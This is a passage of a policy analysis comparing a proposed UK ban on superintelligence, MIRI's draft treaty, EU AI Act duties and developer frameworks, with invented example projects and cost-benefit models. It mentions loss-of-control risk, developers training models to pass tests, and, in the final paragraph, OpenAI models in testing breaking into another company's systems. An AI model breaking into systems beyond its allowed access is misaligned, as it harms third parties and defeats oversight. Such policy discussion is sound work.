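Clause 14, the bill's most direct ban, forbids anyone to work intentionally towards AI that carries out AI research "to a substantial extent" with "material autonomy". The research covered includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data and designing chips. A prosecutor would not have to prove any risk of superintelligence, and the offence applies long before superintelligence exists.

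The draft would also cover some of the work that leading developers already do. It applies to a project if a substantial part of its technical, computing or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the draft would probably cover a London team that planned and managed experiments on American computers. It would not cover a project that a company moved entirely abroad.

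A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A developer could therefore let an AI system run experiments all night if an employee had approved the plan that evening. The draft is more lenient here than on precursor skills, for which it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The definition of automated research has no such words, so approval from a researcher who signed off fifty plans in ten minutes without reading them might count.

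### Where the ban depends on a judgement of risk

The reckless form of the offence matters more for most developers of general-purpose models, because they are not deliberately trying to teach their models the four skills. This form works much like a negligence rule.

Suppose a company only wanted a better programmer, but its new model breaks into eight of ten simulated networks unaided, while its old one broke into two. A court would first have to decide whether the improvement is "material", meaning that an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. If so, under the draft, the court would presume a substantial risk that the company's work could lead to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. Ignoring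 test results would count against the company, and extra precautions would help it only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence rather than to manage one.

A company that considered the risk carefully and took every precaution might therefore train the better, general model lawfully, while the specialist firm in Leeds might break the law by setting out to improve a much weaker system. This is strange because the general model is probably the more dangerous of the two. It follows from punishing intention more readily than outcome, as criminal law generally does.

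The Home Secretary would prescribe the basic precautions. Developers would have to filter out training data that teaches the four skills, avoid rewarding those skills in training, and manage other abilities that are likely to improve them. The last duty is the hardest because programming helps with hacking, and skill in negotiation helps with manipulation. A strict version would therefore limit most improvements to a general model, while a mild one would limit very little.

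To choose between them, the Home Secretary would need a published "precautionary assessment" explaining how each activity might improve a precursor skill, how each precaution would reduce the risk, and why the precautions are adequate but no more restrictive than necessary. The government would review the assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer would also have to be proportionate to its risk, which is the basic principle of risk-based regulation. Breaking these rules would be an offence in itself. It would also establish recklessness if the breach were materially connected with the risk and there were no evidence to the contrary.

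The Home Secretary could also act before a trial. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, they could issue an emergency direction stopping the work for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. They would first have to weigh how severe and imminent the risk was, and whether a milder measure would be enough. They could renew the direction if the same test was met.

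The draft thus contains nearly as much risk assessment as the EU's Code of Practice, but it assigns the work to different people. Under the Code, a company sets its own limit for acceptable risk, which the AI Office may challenge. The draft has a minister set the precautions and a court decide whether the company was reckless. Inspectors could also test a model and forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

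### Penalties up to life imprisonment

| Offence in the draft | What makes it an offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development | Intention or reckless disregard | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention | The same |
| Automated AI research | Intention | The same |
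| Neglecting prescribed precautions | No reasonable excuse | A fine that the Home Secretary sets by regulation |
| Disobeying a suspension notice or emergency direction | No reasonable excuse | Two years' imprisonment and a fine |
| Giving false information or destroying records | Intention to conceal | Two years' imprisonment and a fine |

For a company with worldwide turnover of £50 billion, the fine for the most serious offences could reach £5 billion. For each day the offence continued, a court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover, about £6.8 million. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model, its training data and the relevant hardware, and normally their destruction.

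Individual employees could be liable as well. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence is treated as having committed it, unless they show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft softens this by protecting whistleblowers and creating a scheme for reporting accidents. Without such a scheme, a developer that discovered an alarming ability in its model would have a strong reason not to report it.

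### Why the UK government refused its support

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill on the day Sobel presented it, but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to reconsider. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

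Ministers under the previous government had given a fuller answer. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, that its possible development "must be taken seriously", and that the UK already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Uncertainty is a fair objection to a crime that carries a life sentence, since people should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. The point about existing rules is weaker, because British laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety mostly concern how people use AI or what they sell, and do little to control what a developer trains in private.

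The refusal probably ended the bill's chances of becoming law. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills, which come from individual MPs instead of the government, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. MPs were due to debate the bill's principles at second reading on Friday 13 November 2026, but that debate appears not to have taken place. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a separate debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP, which could hardly have been the first if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill.

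Sobel seems to have wanted more than to pass this text. He argued in PoliticsHome that the government must treat superintelligence as a national security priority and put AI safety on the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He says he is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

The government has since moved toward inspection. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers in October as struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address. That month, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems,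 wherever in the world the companies are. Although the clause is narrower than Sobel's ban, it has a wider geographic reach, because the ban would not apply to work done wholly abroad.

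## How would each set of rules treat the same AI project?

Four invented projects make the rules easier to compare:

- Project A is a general-purpose model that a company trains with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells in Europe. It answers questions, writes programs and makes realistic pictures.
- Project B starts with a model that anyone can download. A small software firm trains it for a further 3 × 10²³ FLOP to make it better at programming.
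- Project C is an AI system that designs and runs experiments to improve general-purpose AI. Its developer uses it only inside the company.
- Project D is a small image model that a website sells for undressing people in photographs without their consent.

Suppose that MIRI's draft treaty, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the British bill were all law, and that a substantial part of each project's work were done in the United Kingdom, since the British bill would not otherwise apply.

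### Training compute for real models

Project A is about the size of a leading model from 2025. Epoch AI published these estimates in the middle of that year:

- GPT-4: 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Llama 3.1-405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵
- Claude Sonnet 4: 5.0 × 10²⁵
- Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training: 5.2 × 10²⁵
- GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10²⁵
- Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10²⁶
- Grok-3: 4.6 × 10²⁶

The two Llama figures are fairly solid, because Epoch AI could calculate them from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It calls the Claude 4 figures speculative. For some other models, it infers compute from test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of up to that size would put Project A between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's threshold and MIRI's limit, but only the top of it exceeds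 California's SB 53 threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Newer models do not always take more compute to train. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which expected GPT-6 to take more than either. These comparisons cover only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it.

At Heim and Koessler's rate of about $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, Project A would cost $35 million to train and Project B about $210,000. A thousand H100 chips running at half their top speed would train Project B in a week.

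Image models are much smaller. Epoch AI found none trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and training Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the maker of Project D adapts a free image model with another 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in just over two days.

### The results

| Rule | A: large model on sale | B: extra training | C: in-house AI research | D: undressing app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
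| Article 5 of the AI Act | Allowed with duties. It makes realistic pictures, so it needs safeguards against undressing people. | Untouched. Programming is not a listed practice. | Untouched. AI research is not a listed practice. | Forbidden. Its intended purpose decides. |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Allowed with duties. Its compute is five times the threshold. | Untouched. The firm adds too little compute. | Unclear. The developer does not sell it. | Untouched. Its compute and abilities are far too low. |
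| Developer framework | Allowed, with duties if tests show a dangerous ability. | Untouched. The firm has no framework. | Allowed, with duties if it speeds up AI progress enough. | Untouched. The frameworks deal with catastrophic harm. |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbidden. Its compute is 50 times the limit. | Forbidden. Its compute is three times the limit for post-training. | Forbidden or monitored. The type of research decides. | Untouched. The extra training is far below 10²² FLOP. |
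| 2025 statement | Untouched. It does not outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. | Untouched, for the same reason. | Unclear. Nobody knows whether its research would produce superintelligence. | Untouched. It only edits pictures. |
| British bill, in ControlAI's draft | Unclear. It depends on gains in skills such as hacking, and on the developer's care. | Unclear, for the same reason. | Forbidden, unless a person approves each material stage first. | Untouched. Undressing people is not a precursor skill. |

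### Project A: the large model

Project A needs safeguards under Article 5 only because it makes pictures. The amended article, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers images, video, audio and similar material, so a text-only version would not need them. The provider is responsible for the safeguards. According to the European Union's recitals, customers who use such a system for lawful pictures do not break the ban, even if the provider neglected its safeguards or the system produces a forbidden image by accident.

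Exceeding the EU's compute threshold is enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

A developer framework depends instead on test results, which could differ greatly between two models trained with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took as much compute as Project A. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a model trained with that compute today would match one that needed 27 times as much in 2023 (3 × 3 × 3). The EU's presumption applies to both models, but the newer one might reach several of a framework's thresholds and the older one none.

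MIRI's ban depends on when a model was trained as well as how much compute was used. If the company finished training Project A before the treaty took effect, it could keep selling the model, but an identical model trained afterward would be illegal.

The British bill, drafted by ControlAI, is the hardest to apply. Its test is a material improvement in a precursor skill, but it doesn't specify the starting point. A model trained from scratch begins with no skills, so almost any capable model would show an improvement. If the comparison is with the company's previous model, Project A might show none. The Home Secretary could settle much of this by prescribing test methods and thresholds, though under the draft the results would count as evidence rather than proof.

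### Project B: the extra training

Under the Commission's guidelines, the software firm becomes the provider of a new model only if it adds more than a third of the original model's compute. With 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it can do this only if the original took less than 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Adapting Llama 3.1-405B, for example, would add less than 1%. Even when the firm does become a provider, the combined compute is less than 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the EU's threshold, so the compute rule would not give it systemic-risk duties whichever model it adapts.

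The answer would change if the provider of a systemic-risk model did the same training itself, because the provider would already have duties for the model and its own framework might require new tests. Under both sets of rules, who does the training matters more than what the training does to the model.

MIRI's draft forbids this training no matter who does it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the limit on post-training would apply to all of them. Oddly, the firm could still ask permission to use the same 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model from scratch. It might also split the extra training into four runs of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Because the limit applies to each run separately, all four would comply, but inspectors would have to approve each one and could refuse.

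The British bill is a little easier to apply to Project B than to Project A because testers can compare the model's hacking skills before and after the training.

### Project C: the in-house researcher

Whether systemic-risk duties apply to Project C depends on the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which lawmakers left unchanged when they amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, 2026). If Project C runs on a model the company also sells, the company already has duties for that model. If the company built the model for its own research and sells nothing that depends on it, the exemption probably applies. If the company uses the model only internally but a service for customers depends on that use, the Act may cover it.

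Project C might never break MIRI's compute limits, since it could run an existing model without training it. But the draft's research restrictions would cover the project if its experiments would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than the use of an existing model for dangerous research. They suggest that reviewers also examine training data for signs that a developer is teaching a model to automate AI research, but this would not help if the developer used a model it already had.

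The British ban depends on whether a person approves the research in advance. The clause in ControlAI's draft that defines this test also needs correcting, because it refers to itself instead of to the list of research tasks.

### Project D: the undressing app

Project D is illegal under Article 5 even if its maker adds a warning or a watermark. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has also required labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). With a label, viewers can see that the picture is false, but the person in it still hasn't consented.

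The other five rules don't cover Project D because they apply to large training runs, catastrophic abilities or progress towards superintelligence. Project D is the only one of the four projects that Article 5 forbids, although Project A takes half a million times as much compute as Project D's extra training.

### Projects that fall between the rules

Projects B and C have few duties under the rules now in force, and a company that combined them would be covered even less. Suppose a start-up with no framework downloads a powerful model, uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train it to do AI research, and runs it only in its own offices. Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not cover this work. The start-up adds too little compute to take on systemic-risk duties, and it has no product on the market. MIRI's draft would forbid the training, and the British bill would forbid the research unless someone approved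 each stage, but neither is law.

A country that adopted both the treaty and the bill but had no rule like Article 5 would stop the start-up and leave Project D to its ordinary criminal law. A compute limit low enough to stop Project D would also stop hobbyists and students.

### When a ban and a duty lead to the same result

The provider of Project A would do much the same work under Article 5 as under the systemic-risk duties. Filters, refusal training and monitoring could serve both purposes, and the model stays on sale.

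Project C would probably continue under either the British ban or a framework like Anthropic's. The ban would require an employee's approval before each stage, and the framework would require logs and better security. The approvals might slow the research more than the logs, especially if employees read the material before approving it. A breach would have very different consequences, because the British offence carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

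A duty can also stop a project. If the developer of Project A has signed the EU's Code of Practice and cannot reduce an unacceptable risk, the project would stop because of the developer's own assessment. MIRI's treaty would stop it because of the number of operations.

### When the stage matters more than the form

Article 2(8) applies to the whole AI Act, so it limits the bans as well as the duties. The maker of Project D can train its model without breaking Article 5, and the breach begins when the website offers the product. The developer of Project C may never offer a product, but the British ban and a developer framework can both apply to the project because they cover work inside a company. Whether a rule applies before there is a product to sell therefore matters more for Project C than whether the rule is a ban or a duty.

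For Project A, however, the form of the rule decides the outcome. The EU's duty to notify and MIRI's ban can both apply before training starts, and both depend on the number of training operations. But the EU lets the developer begin after giving notice, while MIRI's treaty makes the run illegal.

A company with both projects would have to send the AI Office a detailed report on Project A before selling it, but might not have to report anything about Project C, even if Project C were more capable.

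## What are the arguments for a ban and for risk-based rules?

Advocates of a ban mostly want it to apply to superintelligence, and many of their opponents accept strict rules for powerful models. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can find out how dangerous a system is before it does irreparable harm. If that is possible, obligations based on evidence of risk will preserve more of AI's benefits than a ban would, but otherwise the evidence will come too late to prevent the harm.

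### A danger that nobody can measure

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no technical method in sight would let people stay in control of AI far more capable than they are. Engineers produce a model by training it on data, so they can test what it does without understanding how it works. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. If so, a law capping the yearly probability of catastrophe at one in a million would be useless, because no test could show whether a model met the cap.

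Regulators have better evidence about nuclear power than about superintelligence, which has no operating record. The US target is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores, or one per 4,000 years of operation. Engineers can use that record to check and improve their calculations.

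Surveys of experts are a poor substitute for known odds, because they collect opinions about something nobody has observed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that forecasts of human extinction often have a median of around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of surveyed researchers see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that risk regulation often deals with uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, rather than with risk in the strict sense. It adds that labels such as "unacceptable" and "high" contain value judgements that supporters of these systems mostly fail to acknowledge.

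Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the probability as constant, but it is less useful to a regulator, who must still judge whether a company's care has made the risk small enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

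Advocates of a ban can't avoid estimates either. MIRI had to choose a compute limit without knowing how much compute a superintelligence would take.

### A break-even calculation

Forbidding a project is worthwhile when the probability of disaster (*p*) times the loss (*L*) is greater than the benefit that the ban delays (*B*):

*p* × *L* > *B*

Suppose that a ban would delay benefits worth $10 trillion and that a disaster would cost $500 trillion, about four years of the world's economic output. The break-even probability is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. If the best estimate is also 2%, an error of a factor of ten in either direction decides the matter:

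| Probability of disaster | Expected loss if the project goes ahead | Cost of a ban | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | Allow it |
| 2% | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | Neither |
| 20% | $100 trillion | $10 trillion | Ban it |

If the three probabilities are equally likely, the expected loss averages $37 trillion, nearly four times the cost of the ban. The average is far above the middle estimate because the highest probability adds $90 trillion to that estimate, while the lowest subtracts only $9 trillion. Advocates of a ban therefore treat doubt about the probability as a reason for a ban.

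Supporters of risk-based rules see the same doubt as a reason to learn more. Suppose a perfect test could reveal which probability is right before the danger arises. The government would allow the project at 0.2% and forbid it at 20%. At 2%, it would lose $10 trillion whether it allowed the project or not. The average cost would be (1 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3, or $7 trillion, which is $3 trillion less than the cost of a ban.

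The test has to be very reliable, though. If it misses the danger one time in ten, the expected cost in the 20% case where the danger is real rises from $10 trillion to $19 trillion (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100). That brings the overall average to $10 trillion, no better than the ban. And if only a finished superintelligence could reveal the danger, no test could detect it beforehand.

These dollar figures are invented, and different figures would give a different answer. The forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but called any such estimate very speculative. It also warned that people who value only their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

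### Irreversible harm and lost lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the best-known advocates of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, failing to ban superintelligence would be a far worse mistake than banning it needlessly, because a government can lift a ban later but nobody can reverse human extinction.

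The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that waiting also causes irreversible harm, because people die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

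His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Where *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

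This holds for any risk below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure is not an argument against a temporary ban, because that model compares launching only with never launching. Bostrom's more detailed models usually favour a delay of less than ten years, and for many assumptions he would develop the ability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Longer halts do badly on his figures. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, about 22% would die during a ten-year ban. If the risk of launching now is 20%, such a ban would lower life expectancy even if it removed the entire risk. But the case for haste depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success adds only 20 years of life, the ban is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from 20% to below 16%.

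An average also doesn't show how the gains and losses are distributed. Launching with a 96% risk of killing everyone would still raise average life expectancy, but many people would refuse that gamble. Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, though he notes that giving weight to future generations can justify very long delays if they make extinction less likely. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and has reason to want a cure for ageing, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

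A ban could keep some of the benefits in Bostrom's calculation. MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models and specialised AI for drug discovery in use, so the loss would be the cures that only more capable general systems could find, and nobody knows how many there are.

### Clear lines and later judgements

Miotti argues that governments could police a ban because advanced AI needs rare chips and large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, used freely available satellite images to map the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But such images show computing power, which is only a stand-in for danger. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty plan, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmful AI from harmless AI.

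*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when a line of this kind is worth drawing. A law is a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, like a speed limit of 50 km/h. It is a standard if a court or official settles the content afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule takes more research to write, but a standard is harder to apply, because drivers must guess what a court will think and the court must examine each case. A rule is therefore better when the same situation comes up often, and a standard is better when cases are rare and varied.

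A rule also forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop a large weather model and allow a smaller model that is good at designing viruses. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is as separate from when its content is decided. Lawmakers can therefore reduce such errors by writing exceptions into a rule in advance, but only for cases they foresee.

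Bans and duties can each take either form:

| | Content fixed in advance | Content settled case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | SB 1047's ban on releases with "unreasonable risk" |
| Duty | The EU's two-week notice for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks |

The claim that a clear line is easier to police supports rules in general, whether they ban or require something. Kaplow argues that rules make more sense the more often similar cases arise. By that reasoning, frontier AI seems better suited to standards, since only a few companies train the largest models and each new model differs from the last.

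A judgement after the event is useful only if it can still deter or repair the harm. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, and no court would exist after human extinction. For harm on that scale, someone has to decide what is allowed before the developer acts. A legislature could set a limit for everyone, or an official could examine each project.

A ban on superintelligence also needs a definition, which legislators in Congress and Parliament have struggled to write into their bills. The US government has made this harder. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress agreed, legislators who wanted to ban "superintelligence" would have to specify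 that the ban did not cover the whole AI industry.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

A company that profits from a model has a reason to judge its dangers leniently. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to leaving the remedy to the industry. Anthropic was winning that competition at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf observes that Amodei's concern about the competition had not led him to delay the sale.

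*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, ControlAI, 2026) gives another reason for distrust. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. The report appeared within two weeks of OpenAI announcing that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models.

The US government has nevertheless left most of the judgement to the companies. On the day of the terminology order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. According to Basu, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

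These objections count against self-regulation, but they don't show that a ban is better than duties, because a government could set the limit and check compliance itself. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something close to this. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or deter a release if the risk was unacceptable.

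Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A power to block releases would largely meet that objection, but officials would still have to decide what "unacceptable" means, as they would before lifting a conditional ban.

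### Would a ban move the work abroad?

If one country stops, developers elsewhere may continue with less care. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) similarly argues that strict, broad rules in Britain might deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. It recommends duties based on general principles and suggests stricter ones for models trained with more compute.

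Suppose the ban in the earlier example still costs $10 trillion but removes only a quarter of the danger, because other countries carry on. The break-even probability then rises from 2% to 8%. The three probabilities in that example average 7.4%, so the ban is no longer worthwhile.

In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some countries might refuse to join, and call for strict enforcement that makes evasion difficult and leaves evaders worse off. Roussel and colleagues try to show that states might stop out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

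In a simplified version with invented chances of winning, two equally advanced states each value winning safely at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at minus *C*. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. A win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use.

- If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) and pausing is worth 0.5. Pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 2.
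- If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135*C*. Pausing is better only once *C* exceeds about 22.

A state that thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good should therefore pause if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race if it doesn't. Inspections can change the outcome in this middle range because they give each side a reason to trust the other. If both states think a catastrophe would be less than twice as bad as winning would be good, inspections won't help, since each would rather race.

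Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing as experts, governments and the public become more worried. In their model, whether leaders race depends on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, so leaders who think the danger is exaggerated will race even if they are wrong.

### Can duties tighten in time?

Amodei argues that laws written too early tend to be badly targeted. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed legislation might have created pointless work and missed the worst risks. He supported transparency laws first and wants binding tests now that models can threaten computer networks. He thinks governments may need harsher measures if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

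Amodei's view of slowing down has also changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable now, since current models show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

Waiting for evidence is a problem because governments are slow. Amodei himself worries that their first measures are at least a year behind the technology. Companies can change their policies faster, but Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises to pause as their models improved.

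In November 2026 Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

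Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that after self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would appear before AI reached a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Waits of 60 to 90 days would bring the total to 12 to 18 months, which is much closer, though a company could use older models for the same research in the meantime.

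What people learn during a pause matters as much as its length. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), extending a pause by a month is worthwhile when that month's research removes more future danger than people face while they wait. A pause stops the danger that comes from new abilities, but existing systems remain a threat. Putting more computing power into safety research makes the pause more valuable. A developer that keeps buying chips during the pause will have more of them when it resumes development, and might then advance faster than before.

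### A precedent for a ban: biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so states may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful uses such as vaccine research, but not in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Nearly every country has joined, and none openly claims a right to such weapons.

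However, the convention has no inspection body. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow did not admit the cause until 1992. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that states can ban a whole class of technology and still allow related research. An AI ban might be easier to inspect, at least for now, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, when its generals saw little use for them and had nuclear weapons instead. By contrast, the leading powers see great military and economic value in advanced AI. A single violation would also matter more.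 The Soviet programme broke the convention for years without causing a global disaster, but one hidden project that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would defeat the purpose of an AI ban.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says the treaties on biological and nuclear weapons offer "moral clarity but practical difficulty" as models for AI. Miotti prefers the nuclear example and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record began 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so the treaty cannot explain all of it. The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, and four others now have them.

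### A precedent for risk-based rules: aircraft

Amodei's model for regulating AI is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before American airlines can fly passengers in it. The FAA, not the manufacturer, decides how much risk is acceptable. For a large airliner, a failure that would destroy the plane must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The EU's rules for AI contain no comparable figure.

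The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a licensing authority with real powers can stop a valuable product, but may fail to see the danger in time if it relies on the company's account. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The agency then grounded the plane for 20 months, until Boeing had changed its software and airlines had retrained their pilots.

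AI regulators could copy aviation's independent tests and the power to withdraw approval, but not yet the figure of one in a billion. Engineers calculate that figure from how often parts fail and how the failures combine, and an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Aviation also became safe partly through investigations of thousands of crashes, none of which caused a global catastrophe.

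The rules would also need to apply earlier. A prototype aircraft that fails on a test flight usually endangers only its crew. OpenAI's models, while still in testing, broke into another company's systems, and a rule that only blocked release would not have stopped them.
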